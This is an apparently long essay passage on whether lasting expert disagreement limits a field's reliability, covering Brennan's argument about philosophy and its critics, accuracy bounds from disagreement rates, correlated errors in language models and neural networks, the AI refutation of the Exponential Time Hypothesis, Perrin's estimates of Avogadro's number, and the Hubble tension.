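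The example shows that a field full of disagreement can contain a reliable method, but not that this is likely. It is also little help to an outsider who doesn't know which method is reliable. If she knew that one method was always right and the other always wrong, she could find the reliable one by independently checking the answer to one of the six questions, then use it to answer the other five. She would need many more checks if one method were only somewhat better than the other.

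Lo Guercio adds two limits to the argument from shared methods. The argument applies only when the people who disagree use the same method, and it counts only against using that method on the disputed topic. A method that gives conflicting answers about free will might still be reliable in logic. Even on free will, the method may be reliable but badly applied.

Grundmann also considers disagreement about which methods philosophers should use, which is closer to step 1 of the argument. A critic might say that if philosophers can't agree on methods, their choice of methods must be unreliable or arbitrary. Grundmann answers that people already rely on different background methods when they choose, so their disagreement does not show that any one way of choosing is unreliable. He accepts that they may have to use a method to defend that same method, and sees nothing wrong with this. His answer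 may allow a philosopher to keep using a method that is reliable. But supporters of an unreliable method can defend it in the same circular way, so an outsider still has no reason to prefer one method to another.

### What a disagreement counts against

In philosophy, a defeater is information that removes the support for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. For example, someone who thinks one line is longer than another may measure them and find them equal. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source of the belief is unreliable. For example, someone who sees a spot on a wall that looks red may learn that a red light is shining on the wall, which would make even a white spot look red.

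The distinction matters because the bridge premise concerns the quality of experts' sources. In *Doubts about philosophy?*, Grundmann argues that disagreement with a peer is a rebutting defeater, meaning that someone equally reliable testifies that the belief is false. The disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake, but two highly reliable methods can still conflict occasionally. He also denies that disagreement resembles poor light, because poor light helps to cause a false belief, whereas disagreement results from beliefs that people have already formed.

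In his later article, Grundmann treats some disagreements as undercutting. For example, the diners with the restaurant bill each have reason to suspect their own arithmetic on this occasion. He contrasts them with two equally good election forecasters who predict different winners in a very close race from different but equally representative samples. Each forecaster now has equally strong evidence for and against the prediction, so both should suspend judgment about who won.

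Scientists who use different methods are usually more like the forecasters than the diners. One conflicting result should make them less confident in the disputed claim, but it gives them little reason to abandon their methods. A long series of conflicts is more worrying. If the two forecasters named different winners in every two-candidate election, one of them would be wrong each time, so their average accuracy could be only 50%, however representative their samples seemed.

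Grundmann also argues in the earlier article that philosophers rarely have good reason to think their opponents are equally reliable. Agreement on other questions doesn't establish it. If A and B agree on 70% of questions, 60% of their shared answers are true, and B is right every time they disagree, then A is right 42% of the time and B 72%. Intelligence and training don't establish it either, since most philosophers regard George Berkeley as brilliant but badly mistaken about the nature of reality. Only a track record would, and philosophers seldom have one, because both sides rarely come to agree about who was right. Grundmann concludes that philosophers may keep their opinions.

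But this, like the rarity of exact peers, gives a philosopher little reason to keep a disputed view. Grundmann grants that it does not help a layperson who sees equally reliable experts disagree.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

Brennan uses philosophical reasoning to conclude that philosophical reasoning is unreliable. If he is right, there seems to be little reason to believe him. He replies that philosophy may be reliable on the few matters the argument needs, such as probability and the notions of an epistemic peer and of reliability.

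Paár (2015), in *Disagreement, Self-Refutation and the Minority Report of the Meta-Skeptics*, finds this answer inadequate because any philosopher could claim that philosophy is reliable on just the points their own theory needs. Brennan also needs more than he lists, including an account of philosophical method, a view about what philosophy is for, and a way to weigh true beliefs against false ones. Philosophers disagree about all of these. Paár adds that the problem would remain even if the argument didn't count as philosophy, because able people disagree about the argument itself.

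Grundmann develops a subtler version of the objection. A sceptic who argues from disagreement between peers has to show that the two sides are equally likely to be right. Grundmann thinks that in philosophy this requires a track record, which nobody can compile without knowing who was right about many past questions. The sceptic therefore needs many justified philosophical beliefs to argue that there are hardly any. Grundmann acknowledges that the objection does not show which of the sceptic's premises is false.

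The objection works better against sweeping claims about justified belief than against the argument based on counting rival camps. If ten camps of equal size hold incompatible theories, at most 10% of their members can be right, whether or not they are peers. The objection also doesn't show that philosophy is reliable. Seipel calls it an extremely weak defence, since people might still wonder whether philosophy is worth pursuing even if the sceptic can't consistently say that it isn't.

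The objection is also weaker outside philosophy. A person can argue that disagreement makes economics unreliable without using economics. But the claim that lasting expert disagreement makes every field's results unreliable is itself a philosophical claim that experts persistently dispute, so anyone who holds it has a reason to doubt it.

### No better alternative

A critic might grant that philosophy often fails but reply that nothing else answers its questions better. Brennan answers that the newcomer can decline to form an opinion. In *Is Philosophy Unreliable?* (2012), a short post restating his argument, he notes that Richard Yetter-Chappell, in his response, questions less whether the conclusion is true than whether it should worry anyone.

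Whether staying agnostic is better depends partly on what it involves. Suppose the newcomer starts 10% confident in each of ten theories, and studying gives her good reason to reject five of them. She is now 20% confident in each of the others. She still shouldn't accept any theory by Brennan's standard, but she has learned something. Brennan considers the suggestion that philosophy makes progress by eliminating theories, and replies that refuted theories tend to return in better forms, that there may be infinitely many other theories, and that refuting one is no reason to accept another. These are fair points about accepting a theory, but they don't show that a person who only adjusts her confidence would do better not to study.

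People who need to act, like the doctor choosing between surgery and medication, often can't stay neutral. For them, a method that is right 45% of the time may be worth using if the alternatives do worse. Brennan's 50% standard makes sense for someone who loses nothing by having no opinion, but most people who consult a science are not in that position.

### Methods need shared starting points

Seipel answers Brennan by objecting to the demand that philosophical methods lead most people to true views regardless of what they believe at the start. No method can persuade people who share too few assumptions. Seipel thinks that rejecting the bridge premise is not a promising reply.

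His main example is Peter Singer's argument about famine relief. Singer holds that people ought to prevent very bad things from happening if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. But Singer's principle also implies that people in rich countries should give away far more than most of them do, and critics reject it as too demanding. His supporters reply that ordinary opinion about luxury spending is mistaken. To settle the matter, the two sides would need to share a more secure belief, but one side tends to start from property rights and personal freedom, and the other from equality and impartiality.

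Scientific arguments depend on shared beliefs too. A geologist can't prove continental drift to someone who has no true beliefs about geology, the fossil record or the scratches that glaciers leave on rocks. This failure does not show that geologists' methods are unreliable. Seipel therefore says that before sceptics blame the methods for an unsettled dispute, they must show, case by case, that the two sides share enough beliefs to settle it.

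This is a good objection to inferring bad methods from lasting disagreement, but it doesn't make the disputed answers any more likely to be true. If half the experts hold one view of famine relief and half hold the opposite view, half of them are wrong, whatever caused the disagreement. Seipel accepts that an outsider might want to avoid philosophy for now if its practitioners' starting points differ too much. He denies only that this must be permanent, since people's starting points can change.

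### From philosophy to an experimental field

Experimental scientists can sometimes settle who was right, which Brennan's philosophers can't. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to predict that a comet would return in 1758, and it did. Grundmann cites the prediction as an example of how scientists build a track record. Such a record lets people estimate a method's reliability directly, without counting its supporters, even while experts still disagree about whether the method should work.

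People who disagree about methods also don't always disagree about answers. Brennan's calculation depends on the ten theories being incompatible, and it would give no such limit if ten groups used different methods and got the same result. A dispute can also affect only some answers. One team finds that the top 1%'s share of American income after tax has clearly risen since 1960 and the other finds little change, but both find that the share before tax has risen since 1980. Anyone who applies the argument to economics, epidemiology or alignment research therefore has to show which answers the dispute affects.

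Some questions in an experimental field have no check like Halley's comet. Grundmann notes that some parts of physics, such as cosmology, are much more controversial than the rest, and says no scientist would claim that those parts are established. On questions like these, an outsider is in much the same position as Brennan's newcomer. The income dispute can be only partly checked, because tax audits reveal who received some of the missing income but not all of it.

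## How much disagreement limits accuracy

When two experts give incompatible answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong. This sets an exact limit on how accurate a divided field can be.

Suppose two methods answer the same 100 questions, agree on 60 and give incompatible answers on the other 40. On the 60, both may be right, which makes 120 correct answers. On the 40, at most one of them is right each time, which adds 40 more. At most 160 of their 200 answers are therefore correct, or 80%. In general, if the methods give incompatible answers on a share d of the questions,

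average accuracy ≤ (1 − d) + d/2 = 1 − d/2.

The limit applies to the two methods' average accuracy, so it barely restricts either method alone. If they disagree on 40% of questions (d = 0.4), both could be right 80% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 60% of the time. Their accuracies can't differ by more than d, because they do equally well wherever they agree. If one method is right 95% of the time and disagrees with another on 3% of questions, the second must be right between 92% and 98% of the time.

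On yes-or-no questions, disagreement between two methods sets a minimum as well as a maximum for their average accuracy. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy is at least d/2, where d is the share of questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 40% of questions, their average accuracy is between 20% and 80%. If they disagree on every question, it is exactly 50%, and if they never disagree, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

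Two slightly different numerical estimates can both be close enough to count as right, so the standard for "close enough" has to be set first. Disagreement also sets a minimum for the average error. The two estimates of the top 1%'s share of American after-tax income in 2019 are 15% and 9%. Whatever the true figure is, their errors add up to at least 6 percentage points, so they are wrong by at least 3 points on average.

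### More than two camps

When experts split into several camps on one question, the share who are right is at most the share in the largest camp. Brennan's ten equal camps, for example, give a limit of 10%. The limit can be higher even when there are more camps. Two equal camps give a limit of 50%, but ten camps give a limit of 91% if one has 91% of the experts and the other nine have 1% each.

Over many questions, the experts' average accuracy can't exceed the average share of experts in the largest camp. If all the experts agree on half of the questions, and the largest camp contains 40% of the experts on each of the others, they can be right at most 70% of the time on average. They would reach 70% only if the largest camp were right on every question.

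### Disputes that affect few answers

These limits depend on how often answers differ, and a dispute about methods may change very few answers. Suppose a field's experts are evenly split between two methods, and each side thinks the other's method is worthless, but the methods give the same answer to 950 of the field's 1,000 questions. If those 950 answers are right, and one method is right on each of the other 50 questions, the experts are right 97.5% of the time on average.

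If 90% of the experts used one of the methods, the average could be as high as 99.5%, but only if the popular method was right on all 50 disputed questions. If the less popular method was right on all of them, the average would be 95.5%.

How strongly the experts feel about each other's methods doesn't affect these figures. An outsider needs to know how often the experts' answers differ to apply the limit, and researchers can measure this by giving many analysts the same data. The dispute over the consistency rule may affect few answers, since both sides agree about the resentful trainee.

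A reader who cares only about the 50 disputed questions still relies on experts who are right about those questions at most half the time.

### Agreement with a shared blind spot

Two methods that never disagree can both be wrong. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions and are right on the rest. Then d is zero and the limit is 100%, but each method's accuracy is only 80%. This could happen if two laboratories analysed their measurements differently but used instruments with the same fault. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, which several methods or people tend to make on the same questions because of a shared cause.

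AI language models provide measured examples because researchers can compare their answers with a key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports on 37 models tested on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. There were 160 questions that all 37 got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would typically have chosen the most popular one. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others.

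Shared mistakes also make a majority vote less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without some correct answers to check against. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed many that some models got right.

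### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers can also share an assumption that turns out to be false. Many results in theoretical computer science depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed grows exponentially, meaning that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time proportional to 2^(εn).

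Other researchers used ETH to argue that further problems are hard. For example, they showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a problem about networks without making it much larger. A fast algorithm for the network problem would then also solve 3-SAT quickly, which ETH rules out. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an interview with three leading researchers, says that hundreds of studies rely on ETH. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers do, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

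These papers could not provide 800 independent reasons to believe ETH. Correct proofs from the same assumption can contradict each other only if the assumption is false, and even then someone has to find the contradiction. The papers did provide some evidence, because a fast enough algorithm for any of the problems would have refuted ETH, and nobody had found one. But this evidence was largely the same each time: able people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed.

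OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation on October 26, 2026. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so however small ε > 0 is, the algorithms take less time than 2^(εn) for large enough n.

Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted ETH for years and told the interviewer that he felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised. They disagreed about the hypothesis, but results were still consistent across the papers that assumed it.

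Other assumptions failed at about the same time. Computer scientists had conjectured that deciding whether any three of n integers add up to zero takes time close to n², and had used this to argue for minimum running times for many other problems. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that AI systems refuted this conjecture, ETH and a stronger version of ETH within a few weeks. Relying on several conjectures instead of one would have given little protection, probably because the main evidence for each was the same kind of failed search. Proofs that need no such conjecture would avoid the problem, but current techniques are far from producing them for general models of computation.

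NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination. The damage was smaller than that number suggests, because a proof that a problem is hard if the exponential time hypothesis is true remains valid. However, the proof no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard.

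Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. One such result concerns the problem of finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link. Under ETH, the exponent in the running time had to grow at least in proportion to the number of points, n. Under the older hypothesis, the exponent can't be as low as n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. The weaker results also all depend on a single assumption, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what researchers could use instead if it fails too.

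Whether the field was wrong therefore depends on how precise the question is. ETH is false, but the slightly weaker claim may be true. For problems of practical size, the refutation may change nothing. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of the type it studies bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than anyone could write down.

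### Estimating accuracy when errors are independent

An outsider who can't check a field's answers may want an estimate of its accuracy as well as a limit. That requires an assumption about how often different methods make the same mistakes. The simplest assumption is that two methods are each right on a share p of yes-or-no questions, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when the first is right and the second is wrong, which happens on a share p(1 − p) of questions, or the other way round, which happens just as often. So

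d = 2p(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, then d is 0.18, which is why the two 90% accurate researchers in the earlier example disagreed on 18 questions in 100. But d is also 0.18 if p is 0.1. Suppose someone reversed every answer from both methods. Their accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%, but they would still disagree on the same questions. An outsider therefore can't tell from the rate of disagreement whether the two methods are good or usually wrong, and needs other evidence that they do better than chance, such as a few answers that someone has checked.

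Errors that are not independent cause a more serious problem. Let r be the correlation between the two methods' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the methods always fail together. The formula becomes

d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

The table shows how accurate two equally good methods must be if they disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions and do at least as well as chance.

| Relation between the errors | Accuracy of each method |
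|---|---|
| The methods are never wrong on the same question | 91% |
| Independent errors (r = 0) | 90% |
| r = 0.3 | 85% |
| r = 0.5 | 76% |
| r = 0.6 | 66% |
| r = 0.64 | 50% |

The 91% figure is the limit given at the start of this section, 1 − d/2. Two accurate methods come close to that limit if their errors are independent. An outsider who assumes independence when the methods share many errors will overestimate their accuracy, possibly by a lot.

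A third method helps when the methods are not equally accurate. Suppose three methods with independent errors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first two disagree on 26% of yes-or-no questions, the first and third on 34%, and the second and third on 38%. If errors are independent, the only other accuracies that produce these rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. An outsider who knew that the methods were better than chance could therefore work out each method's accuracy without checking any answers. But a mistake shared by all three would not appear as a disagreement.

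### Two training runs of the same network

In one area of machine learning, disagreement has been a good guide to error even though the errors are not independent. For *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to classify images. The networks in a pair had the same design but differed in chance features of their training, such as the starting values or the order of the images. The researchers then counted how often the two networks gave different answers on new images, which can be done without knowing the correct answers.

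By the limit above, two networks that are each wrong on a share e of images could disagree on any share from 0 to 2e. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to e. In one experiment with photographs in ten classes, networks trained on separate sets of images were wrong 33.6% of the time on average and disagreed 34.8% of the time. Networks trained on the same images but with different starting values were wrong 33.7% of the time on average and disagreed 30.7% of the time.

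The networks' errors must have been correlated, meaning that the networks tended to fail on the same images. If two networks were each wrong on 33.6% of images and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be wrong on about 45% of images, so they would disagree at least that often. The actual disagreement rate was lower.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error by calibration. Suppose that many networks from different training runs classify each image as a cat or a dog. They are calibrated as a group if, among the images that 70% of them call a cat, 70% really are cats, and likewise for every other percentage. The proof for two classes is short:

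1. Take the images that a share q of the networks call a cat. Two networks chosen at random disagree about such an image with probability 2q(1 − q).
2. If the group is calibrated, a share q of these images are cats. A random network is wrong about a cat with probability 1 − q, which contributes q(1 − q) to the error.
3. The other 1 − q of the images are dogs. A random network is wrong about a dog with probability q, which contributes another q(1 − q).
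4. The error on these images is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the rate of disagreement. Since this is true for every q, it is true for the images as a whole.

In a calibrated group, a network disagrees with another network as often, on average, as it disagrees with the truth. If q is 0.7, both rates are 42%. But a shared error breaks the calibration. If every network calls a certain kind of dog a cat, no two networks disagree about those dogs, and the whole group is certain of the wrong answer.

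Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that using the theorem to estimate error is circular. Checking whether a group of networks is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers for that data, and anyone who has those answers can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their article after reading a draft of the criticism. They also suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new images resemble the training images.

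Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion on 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on images of the familiar kind. Calibration was worse still on a collection that included images from another source. Yet error still rose almost in step with disagreement, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found seems to be real, although calibration doesn't fully explain it.

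The pattern is less dependable when the new data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues found that it roughly held for many combinations of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but failed for some, such as when networks trained on photographs classified sketches. Kirsch and Gal report that Garg and colleagues (2022) got better estimates from the networks' confidence than from disagreement, but those estimates also got worse as the new data differed more from the training data.

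Disagreement between some language models would be a poor guide to their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Comparing their answers would reveal almost none of these mistakes. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Mistakes in the answer key might partly explain this, since accurate models would then agree on correct answers that don't match the key.

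An outsider would need to know that a research field's experts were calibrated as a group to estimate its accuracy in this way. For example, answers that 70% of them accept would have to be right about 70% of the time. She could test this only on questions whose answers later became known, so she would again need a track record.

### Which version of the bridge premise is true

If two methods give incompatible answers to a share d of questions, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2, however skilled the experts who use them are. Disagreement about methods does not always limit accuracy in this way, because experts can reject each other's methods even when both methods give the same true answers.

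Reliability can also improve as disagreement about answers increases. Suppose everyone in a field uses a method that is wrong on 20% of questions, and then half of the experts switch to a new method that is always right. The two halves of the field go from never disagreeing to disagreeing on 20% of questions, while the experts' average accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

If there are only two methods, the theorem can't show that most of a field's answers are false, because its upper limit on average accuracy, 1 − d/2, is never below 50%. An outsider could show that only if there were at least three camps and the largest contained less than half of the experts on average. The theorem is more useful to someone with a stricter standard. For example, two methods that conflict on more than 10% of questions can't be right 95% of the time on average.

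## Rival methods applied to the same quantity

Physicists often measure the same quantity in several ways, so they can check whether different methods give different answers. Sometimes the answers agree even though the physicists justify them by incompatible theories. In other cases the answers differ by much more than the stated errors allow.

### The smallest unit of electric charge

Thomson and Planck's agreement about electric charge is a case of the first kind. According to Dellsén and Baghramian's summary, Massimi's account of this agreement also includes Hermann von Helmholtz.

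In 1881 Helmholtz used evidence from chemistry to propose that electricity comes in indivisible units, one for each hydrogen ion. When an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, the amount of gas depends on how much electricity has passed.

Thomson studied cathode rays, which stream from the negative electrode in a tube with almost no air. In 1897 he measured how far electric and magnetic fields bend the rays, which gave the ratio of charge to mass for the particles in them. The ratio was about 1,700 times that of a hydrogen ion, so the particles had either much more charge or much less mass. Later measurements showed that the charge was the same, so the mass was about 1/1,700 of the hydrogen ion's. Thomson thought of charges as the ends of tubes of force in the ether, a substance that physicists no longer believe in.

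Planck calculated the electron's charge from the radiation that hot bodies give off, using his new hypothesis that energy comes in fixed amounts. He got 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Thomson's figure was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 40% higher. Later experiments gave values close to Planck's.

The physicists agreed that there was a unit of charge before they agreed on its size, and Thomson was right that the unit existed, although he was wrong about the ether. Massimi explains this by arguing that each framework captured a real regularity in nature. For example, how far a field bends cathode rays depends on their charge and mass, whatever charge turns out to be. But the case is weak evidence about more hostile disputes, because these physicists accepted each other's experiments and disagreed only about the theory behind them.

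### Counting molecules

Dividing the charge on a gram of hydrogen ions, about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ electrostatic units, by the number of ions gives the charge on each. The number of ions is very nearly Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or an equivalent amount of any other substance. In the early twentieth century some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and estimates of N from the theory of gases ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²².

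Perrin (1926), in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, describes how he narrowed this range. One of his methods treats a drop of cloudy water as a miniature atmosphere:

1. Gases thin out with height. Oxygen at 0°C halves in density every 5 kilometres, and a gas with heavier molecules halves over a shorter distance, in inverse proportion to their weight.
2. Perrin made microscopic resin spheres of equal size and let them settle in water. They also thinned out with height, halving in number every 6 thousandths of a millimetre.
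3. Five kilometres is roughly 800 million times that distance. If the spheres behave like the molecules of a gas, each must weigh roughly 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the water that buoys it up.
4. Perrin knew the size and density of the spheres, so he could calculate their weight. This gave him the weight of an oxygen molecule, and so N.

Perrin's result was 68 × 10²². He then compared it with estimates from other phenomena, some of which did not involve resin spheres.

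| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Spheres thinning out with height | 68 |
| Compression of a concentrated mixture of spheres | 62 |
| Chance variations in the density of such a mixture | 60 |
| Random drift of spheres in a liquid | 64 |
| Random rotation of spheres in a liquid | 65 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
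| Electric charge on specks of dust | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

Encyclopedia.com's *Jean Baptiste Perrin* gives the modern value as about 60.2 × 10²². All but one of the estimates are higher, and Perrin's rough average of 64 × 10²² for the five sphere methods is about 6% too high. The agreement was therefore strong evidence that molecules exist and that N is roughly 60 to 70 × 10²², but weak evidence for any exact figure.

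Close agreement can also be partly luck. Perrin's most careful measurements of drift at first gave 69, almost the same as the 68 from the thinning method. His collaborator René Costantin then found that the spheres move more slowly near the walls of their container, and measurements away from the walls gave 64.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

A result is robust when methods that rest on different assumptions agree on it. The argument from robustness is that several methods with independent faults would be unlikely to agree on a false result. If Perrin's five sphere methods had been worthless and each had given a random number between 40 and 120, all five would fall within 8 of one another, as his did, only about once in 2,200 attempts.

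Stegenga and Menon (2017) set out the probabilities for the general case in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. Suppose a certain result is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Getting that result once multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 4, and getting it from five independent methods multiplies them by 4⁵, or 1,024. Someone who started 1% confident would end up about 91% confident. But if the five methods always succeed or fail together, the last four add nothing, and confidence rises only to about 4%.

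Philosophers disagree about whether Perrin reasoned in this way. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the usual story distorts both Perrin's work and its significance. The calculation holds however Perrin reasoned, provided that the faults are independent.

### Stegenga's objections

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, doubts that scientists can often check a result with an independent method. They may have only one method, since people usually invent new ones to study what existing ones can't. When they have two, they have often adjusted the new one to match the old one, so agreement between them proves little.

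Agreement of this sort has misled biologists. In the 1950s and 1960s they saw an unknown structure inside bacteria under both light and electron microscopes, and after preserving the cells in several ways. They named it the mesosome and spent years trying to find out what it did. Most biologists now think it was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon trace the false agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples, an example of correlated errors.

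A conclusion can still be true when the methods supporting it share a step. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacteria into another. Critics objected that all six tests used material purified in the same way, and that this material could have contained up to 5% protein without anyone detecting it. They were right about this weakness, but the substance was DNA.

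Even evidence from unrelated sources can mislead when combined. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that using different equipment doesn't by itself make evidence independent in the sense the argument needs.

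Stegenga's main objection is that methods usually conflict. When he wrote, doctors who treated influenza mostly thought it spread by close contact, because outbreaks rarely jumped long distances. Some virologists thought it could spread through the air, citing animal experiments, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones, and had no agreed way to weigh one kind of evidence against another. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several methods creates the problem.

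Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, reply that scientists can find out case by case which faults two methods share, without needing a general test of independence. The answer depends on what the methods are used to show. For example, one type of brain scanner tracks oxygen in the blood and another tracks the faint currents that nerve cells produce. The two are largely independent as evidence of which part of the brain is active, but not of what that part does, because researchers interpret both with the same assumptions about where mental functions are located. Independence is also a matter of degree, so methods that share some faults can still support each other to some extent.

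Kuorikoski and Marchionni partly agree with Stegenga about conflicting evidence, accepting that scientists should suspend judgment if they have no principled way to compare its weight. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) defends a more active role for robustness, using examples from clinical research to argue that it can still guide inquiry when results conflict. This seems right. Although an outsider can't tell from a conflict whom to believe, the conflict shows that something is wrong, and scientists can then change one part of a method at a time to find the source of the difference.

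### Two routes to the expansion rate

Astronomers have spent about a decade applying rival methods to the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. They give the rate in kilometres per second per megaparsec, where a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years. At a rate of 70, a galaxy one megaparsec farther away than another recedes 70 kilometres per second faster.

Astronomers can measure the rate with a distance ladder, which Chen and Wang (2026), in *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant*, describe in detail. Its most precise version works as follows:

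1. Geometry gives the distances to some nearby stars and galaxies. For example, a nearby star seems to shift slightly as the Earth goes round the Sun.
2. These distances reveal the true brightness of Cepheids, pulsating stars that are brighter the more slowly they pulsate. Astronomers can then judge the distance of a farther galaxy by how faint its Cepheids look.
3. Some of those galaxies have contained a type Ia supernova, an exploding star that is visible much farther away. The Cepheid distances reveal how bright these explosions really are.
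4. Supernovae in very distant galaxies then give the distances to those galaxies. Astronomers compare the distances with the galaxies' speeds, which they get from the stretching of their light.

The other route starts from the cosmic microwave background, light left over from the early universe. The Planck satellite mapped tiny variations in this light. Cosmologists fit their standard model of the universe to the map and use the fitted model to predict how fast the universe is expanding today, so the prediction depends on the model.

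The local measurements give a faster expansion. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) combines many of them and compares the result with predictions from the early universe.

| Basis of the figure | Expansion rate |
|---|---|
| Cepheids and supernovae (the SH0ES team, 2022) | 73.04 ± 1.04 |
| Many local methods (Casertano and colleagues, 2025) | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Seven local routes (Chen and Wang, 2026) | 73.30 ± 0.92 |
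| Planck satellite and the standard model | 67.36 ± 0.54 |
| Planck, two ground-based telescopes and the standard model | 67.24 ± 0.35 |
| Spacing of galaxies, formation of the first elements and the standard model | 68.51 ± 0.58 |

The difference between 73.50 and 67.24 is 6.26, or about 9%. Scientists compare such a gap with the combined error, which here is √(0.81² + 0.35²), or 0.88, so the gap is 7.1 times the error. If the stated errors are right and follow a bell curve, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in a trillion times. *CHASE Spectral Survey I* (2026) gives 6.4 instead of 7.1 because it compares the same local figure with Planck's result alone, which has a larger error.

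The conflict therefore almost certainly has a cause other than chance. *CosmoVerse Data Challenge* (2026) lists three possibilities: an error in the measurement of the early light, an error in the distance ladder, or a fault in the standard model. The figure in the last row of the table counts against the first possibility, because it doesn't use the early light but is still well below the local figures. If the standard model is at fault, both groups may have measured what they observed correctly, and the conflict would reveal something new about the universe.

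### Looking for the fault in the ladder

Astronomers have tested the distance ladder one part at a time. An error in the geometric distances would affect every later step, but those distances would have to be about 9% too short to explain the whole gap. Three unrelated kinds of geometric measurement agree on the brightness of Cepheids, and together they fix the distance scale to within about 0.8%.

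Some researchers also suspected that Cepheids in distant galaxies look too bright because their light blends with that of neighbouring stars. This would make the galaxies seem too close and the expansion too fast. The James Webb Space Telescope can separate the stars better than Hubble can. *CosmoVerse Data Challenge* concludes that blending does not explain the gap, though the Webb sample is smaller and gives a less precise rate.

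Astronomers can also measure distances with red giant stars instead of Cepheids. Red giants reach a nearly fixed brightness just before the helium in their cores ignites, so the brightest ones in a galaxy indicate its distance. The Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP), a rival to the SH0ES team, developed this method and in 2021 reported a rate of 69.8 ± 1.7, between the two sides' values. *Dissecting the Hubble tension* (2026) recounts the debate this started about whether red giants give a lower rate or the two teams' procedures explain the difference.

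The debate has continued with data from the Webb telescope. *The Hubble tension* (2026), a review of the past decade, reports a CCHP figure of 68.81 from red giants, with a combined error of about ±2.2. The SH0ES team used the same kind of star but a fuller sample of galaxies, and got between 72.1 and 73.3. The choice of galaxies may therefore matter more than the choice of star. CCHP's 2024 figure from Cepheids was 72.05 ± 3.60, which is closer to the SH0ES results. The CCHP red giant figure is too imprecise to settle much, since it fits the prediction from the early universe and is only about two error bars below 73.50.

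Casertano and colleagues tried to keep such choices from affecting their answer. About 40 specialists, including members of competing groups, met in Bern in March 2025. Before calculating anything, they voted on which methods to trust most and agreed to publish whatever rate came out. Leaving out either the Cepheids or the red giants hardly changed the result. Replacing the supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1, though it doubled the uncertainty.

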